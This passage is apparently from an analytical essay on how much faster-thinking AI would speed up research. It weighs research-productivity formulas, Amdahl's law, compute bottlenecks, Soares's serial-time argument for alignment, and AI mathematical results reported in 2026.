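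Speed has no exponent because the model assumes no waiting. If everyone involved in research thinks, reads and talks a million times faster, and nothing they need from outside delays them, they do the same research in a millionth of the time.

If λ is 0.75, a millionfold speedup initially makes technology grow 1,000,000 times as fast, while a millionfold increase in the number of researchers makes it grow about 31,600 times as fast (a million to the power of 0.75). Matching the speedup by hiring alone would require a hundred million times as many researchers.

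Neither advantage lasts. In this model, the technology level is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power of 1/β. If β is 2.4, a millionfold increase in cumulative research eventually raises the technology level only about 316-fold. By then progress is a million times harder, which cancels the speedup and returns the growth rate to its original level.

Most of the gain comes early. If technology was growing by 2% a year before the speedup and the number of researchers stays constant, the fast researchers would raise the level of technology tenfold in about two days, a hundredfold in 16 months, and by the full factor of 316 in about 21 years. A million times as many researchers working at ordinary speed would need two months for the tenfold rise. The two-day figure depends heavily on the assumption that the fast researchers never have to wait, since the commercial laboratories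 in Yudkowsky's scenario needed more than two days to deliver a protein.

The values of λ and β are also hard to estimate. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. The participant blamed the organisation of science and concluded that extra scientists now add almost nothing, which would mean a λ near zero. Someone who had done experiments on graphene replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, which would mean a high β. Their first experiment had been simple, and each one after it was much harder. The historical record fits either explanation, but a fast mind would avoid only the problems caused by how science is organised.

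The post argues that a single fast system can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. It can do the parts of a job one at a time, without spending time on meetings and messages. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but the post suggests that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This seems optimistic for a copy of one person, who might make the same mistake in each approach.

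Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens when AI makes research labour plentiful. The pace of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour or the means of dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Epoch AI thinks labour has usually been scarcer, but this could change if the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. Teams of AI agents are an early attempt to put many AI researchers to work together. A single faster researcher would not have to divide up the work or coordinate it with others.

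### Twenty-five years in a row

The difference between speed and numbers matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares argues that "serial time is a key resource" for this work. He supposes that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

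The four long pieces can run at the same time, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, that leaves one spare year. Anything that brings the AI two years closer is then fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of the other work. Soares was answering colleagues who argue that research that makes AI more capable is justified because it helps alignment even more.

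He expects the long pieces of work to be theoretical, because somebody has to find the right concepts before others can use them. In the worst case, he thinks, a field must wait for a new generation that grows up with a half-finished theory and is young enough to see the problem afresh. Observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide among researchers.

One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering speeds up when many people join in, as it does in wartime. Another answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knew even in principle how to do it. Another reply was that people might not need a complete theory, because if they could make AIs of roughly human ability safe enough, those AIs could help with the next, more capable ones. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a later post,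 accepted Soares's premise for the sake of discussion and asked readers for ways around it.

Soares made up the figure of 25 years for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. But if he is broadly right, alignment needs fast researchers more than additional ones. At 10,000 times human speed, 25 years of thought take 22 hours. Bostrom discusses a similar possibility later in *Superintelligence*, in which a project with a six-month lead runs careful, cooperative emulations at 100,000 times human speed, giving them fifty thousand subjective years to work out how to control AI. If the researchers were ordinary AIs instead of emulated people, the project would have to trust them before they knew how to make AI trustworthy.

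*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends the point from research to computation. Predicting where a set of billiard balls will be after a thousand collisions generally requires calculating each collision before the next. The paper argues that many important problems, including physical simulation and some mathematical reasoning, also have to be worked through in sequence, and that extra parallel hardware cannot solve them efficiently. Its formal argument relied on a then-unproven conjecture in complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation problems require. AI developers have mostly gained computing power by running more calculations in parallel, but the hypothesis implies that some problems will also need longer sequences of calculations.

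Language models produce such chains by writing out their reasoning one token at a time, so their token rate is a rough guide to their serial speed. People speak at about 150 words per minute, or a little over three tokens per second. The typical large models Erdil examined in 2024 were about 15 times as fast. In 2026, some services that use specialised chips produce more than 1,000 tokens per second, about 300 times as fast as speech, though mostly with smaller models. A millionfold advantage over speech would require more than three million tokens per second, over 3,000 times as fast as these services.

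Speech is a crude standard for comparing speeds of thought, because people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens about something a person sees at a glance. A fairer test would compare how long a person and a model take to finish the same task.

Recent forecasts of rapid progress do not depend on a mind a million times faster than a human's. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They base this on the total amount of thinking that AI systems do, which they estimate is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. In the research formula, with λ at 0.75, making progress ten times faster would at first take about 22 times as many researchers, all thinking at human speed.

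## The view that experiments and computing power set the pace

The research formula leaves out time spent waiting for experiments and computing power, so it implies that a mind that thinks a million times faster would do a million times as much research. Some critics think this waiting would cancel most of the advantage.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave an early version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a version of the mail-order protein scenario from the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

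Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and that experiments on living things take "calendar time". A simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but somebody would still have to check it against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

Kelly suggests that thinking may be a small part of science, but he never estimates how much of science is waiting. He also accepts that AI could speed up discovery significantly, so his conclusion that readers "can relax" is too strong. A cure that took two years to develop instead of forty would be an enormous change, even though it would not be instant.

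### What becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and Amodei asks what would similarly hold back these AIs. He lists five limits:

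- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Small errors grow so quickly in chaotic systems that even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
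- **Human constraints.** These include laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Chaos is an example of a limit that speed hardly affects, because thinking faster doesn't improve measurements. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

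Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. One is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that researchers adapted from a bacterial immune system. He says that biologists had known of the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, so cleverer researchers might have got there much sooner. But biologists spent some of those years getting data, and it took an experiment in 2007 to confirm what CRISPR does for bacteria.

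Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to a thousand years' progress in that time, but "very skeptical" of a hundred years' progress in one year. These guesses are compatible if experiments take some minimum time but many projects can run in parallel. In that case, raising the AIs' speed from 100 times human speed to a million times would do little to shorten that minimum.

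### How a little waiting cancels a lot of speed

Amdahl's law makes the argument exact. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let f be the waiting share, the fraction of a project's present duration that goes on outside events that faster thought does not shorten. If everything else speeds up by a factor of s, then:

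overall speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Waiting share (f) | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 999 |

If waiting takes up 10% of a ten-year project, a millionfold speedup cuts the nine years of thinking to less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year. At a hundredfold speedup it takes a year and 33 days, so the extra factor of 10,000 saves about a month. Five minutes of unavoidable waiting in the ten years would halve the benefit of a millionfold speedup.

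The waiting share, f, is easy to underestimate because researchers can do other work while they wait. Suppose a biologist spends a week writing a paper while some cells grow. A mind a million times faster would finish the paper in a fraction of a second and then wait for the cells. So f has to include the time taken by any outside event that would hold up the project if the thinking were instant.

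The formula also treats f as fixed, which is the main objection to using it as a forecast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that plenty of thinking can reduce the need for new experiments, and they add that simulations can substitute for them. When experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the best ones. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around some limits eventually, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn things that now require experiments on live animals.

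Suppose the year of waiting in the ten-year project consists of twelve month-long experiments, each depending on the last. If a fast mind can design three experiments that answer the same questions, the wait falls to three months and the overall speedup rises from 10 to 40. Here fast thinking helps almost entirely by avoiding experiments. How often experiments can be avoided depends on the field. A drug trial that measures three-year survival takes at least three years, however well it is designed.

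MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could produce a century's worth of overall progress in a decade, even if medicine stood still. That progress would do little for a patient who needed a new treatment or an AI that needed one particular machine.

They allow for physical limits. In the previous section's calculation, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress required 22 times as many researchers. That number rises to about 80 if thinking has a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs, which don't grow, have the other 30%. In a footnote they make a more pessimistic assumption, that extra researchers take the easily divided tasks first and eventually have little to do but wait for experiments. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress only 13 times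 faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

### When the scarce instrument is a computer

Experiments may also limit the pace of AI research, even though it needs no cell cultures or telescopes. Researchers test many of their ideas by training AI models, which takes a great many chips. If AIs take over the research and the supply of chips stays the same, a shortage of chips for experiments may limit progress. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected software improvements to be the fast part of an intelligence explosion.

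Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. When it is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can break through. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is:

output = (½C^ρ + ½T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

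C is computing power and T is thinking, and both equal 1 today. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. With C held at 1, ten times as much thinking multiplies output by 1.8, a million times as much multiplies it by just under 2, and no amount of thinking can more than double it. This is Amdahl's law with a waiting share of one half. If σ is 2 and C is still 1, a millionfold increase in thinking multiplies output by about 250,000.

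Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reviews estimates from other parts of the economy, which imply that unlimited thinking would speed up AI progress by between 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of substitution between labor and capital of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which Davidson converts into a maximum speedup of about six times.

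Davidson doubts that these estimates apply. They typically come from situations where the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, so applying them to an intelligence explosion requires extrapolating by many orders of magnitude. They also concern the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might be faster or smarter. And an AI company can run smaller experiments or stop failing ones early, which has no obvious equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He finds a ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could improve its own software enough within a year, without new hardware, to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

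Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research they want to do. Under that assumption, if a company buys much more computing power per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

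This method gave a σ of 2.58. But as models grow, researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

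Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This means the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, so the data are a poor basis for judging whether researchers could manage with fewer. The higher estimate also dropped to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they changed how they calculated the price of computing power.

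Even perfect data of this kind would provide little evidence about the effects of speed, because companies could hire more people but could not hire anyone who thought 50 times faster.

### A company with one week to work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, approaches the question by imagining slower researchers instead of faster ones. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power:

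| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | No better than today's median at leading AI companies | Similar to today's leading AI companies | World-class |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 subjective years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt estimates that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved with slower and fewer researchers. If losing that much speed and staff slows progress at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp's algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp's.

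This 20-fold speedup is large, but much smaller than the research formula gives without any waiting. Greenblatt assumes a parallelisation exponent of about 0.3 for the jump to 200,000 staff, so 50 times as many people speed up research by a factor of about 3.2. Multiplied by the 50-fold speed, this gives about 160, even ignoring the better staff. A waiting share of about 4% would reduce that to 20. If that share stayed fixed, a millionfold speedup would raise the result only to about 23.

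The comparison assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and they may not be. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water doesn't produce a hundred times as much wheat. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years without researchers hitting such a limit. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people. Human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could make the same argument that extra speed would be of little use.

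One reader objected that SlowCorp does badly partly because its staff would be using methods designed for companies with more time. A company used to having a week of work and a vast number of chips would have automated more of its experiments. The example therefore makes the loss from slow thinking look larger than it would be once people had adapted, which weakens the case for a large gain from speed.

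A more serious objection is that the growth in computing power didn't give researchers more large experiments, because the largest models grew too. Small experiments can be misleading because the benefits of some improvements depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. Some other scale-dependent improvements had little benefit, or did harm, when researchers tried them on small models. A fast mind with thousands of promising ideas might therefore still have to wait for a few large experiments.

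Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the main limit, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the previous decade, which he says it did not. The number of such experiments the world could run fell substantially in that time, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. But AI companies hired many more researchers in those years, and their extra work could have hidden a growing shortage of experiments. Another possible reply to the argument is that a company could stop enlarging its models for a while, so that each improvement in algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a full-size experiment.

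More recent modelling hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that a software-driven explosion occurs in 49% of simulations based on recent trends. The model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, which Tadepalli says could hold back progress. The 49% figure therefore applies to a world where large experiments don't limit progress.

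### What happened in 2026

Mathematical research involves almost no waiting for experiments, and AI sped it up dramatically in 2026. The forum writer djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved in November with the company's internal models.

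In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. They are better evidence for the quality of AI thinking than for its speed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.

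A person speaking non-stop would take between three and a half days and ten weeks to produce that many tokens. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on many of the problems, so a longer chain of thought can't be the main reason the AI succeeded. Large teams of agents weren't the reason either. It did help that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the model could work on many of them at once. Speed mattered mainly because the answers came in hours instead of weeks.

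The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expected them to come once mathematicians understood the new ideas, unless people were willing to leave that work to AI as well. Even if AI produces proofs quickly, their practical use may therefore still have to wait for people to understand them.

AI companies also report that AI has sped up their research. But as Tadepalli points out, each company publishes different statistics, and it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter most for forecasting an intelligence explosion. A reported speedup could also come from better ideas or extra labour instead of faster thinking. To measure the effect of speed alone, a company would have to run the same AI researchers at two different speeds, with the same computing power for experiments.
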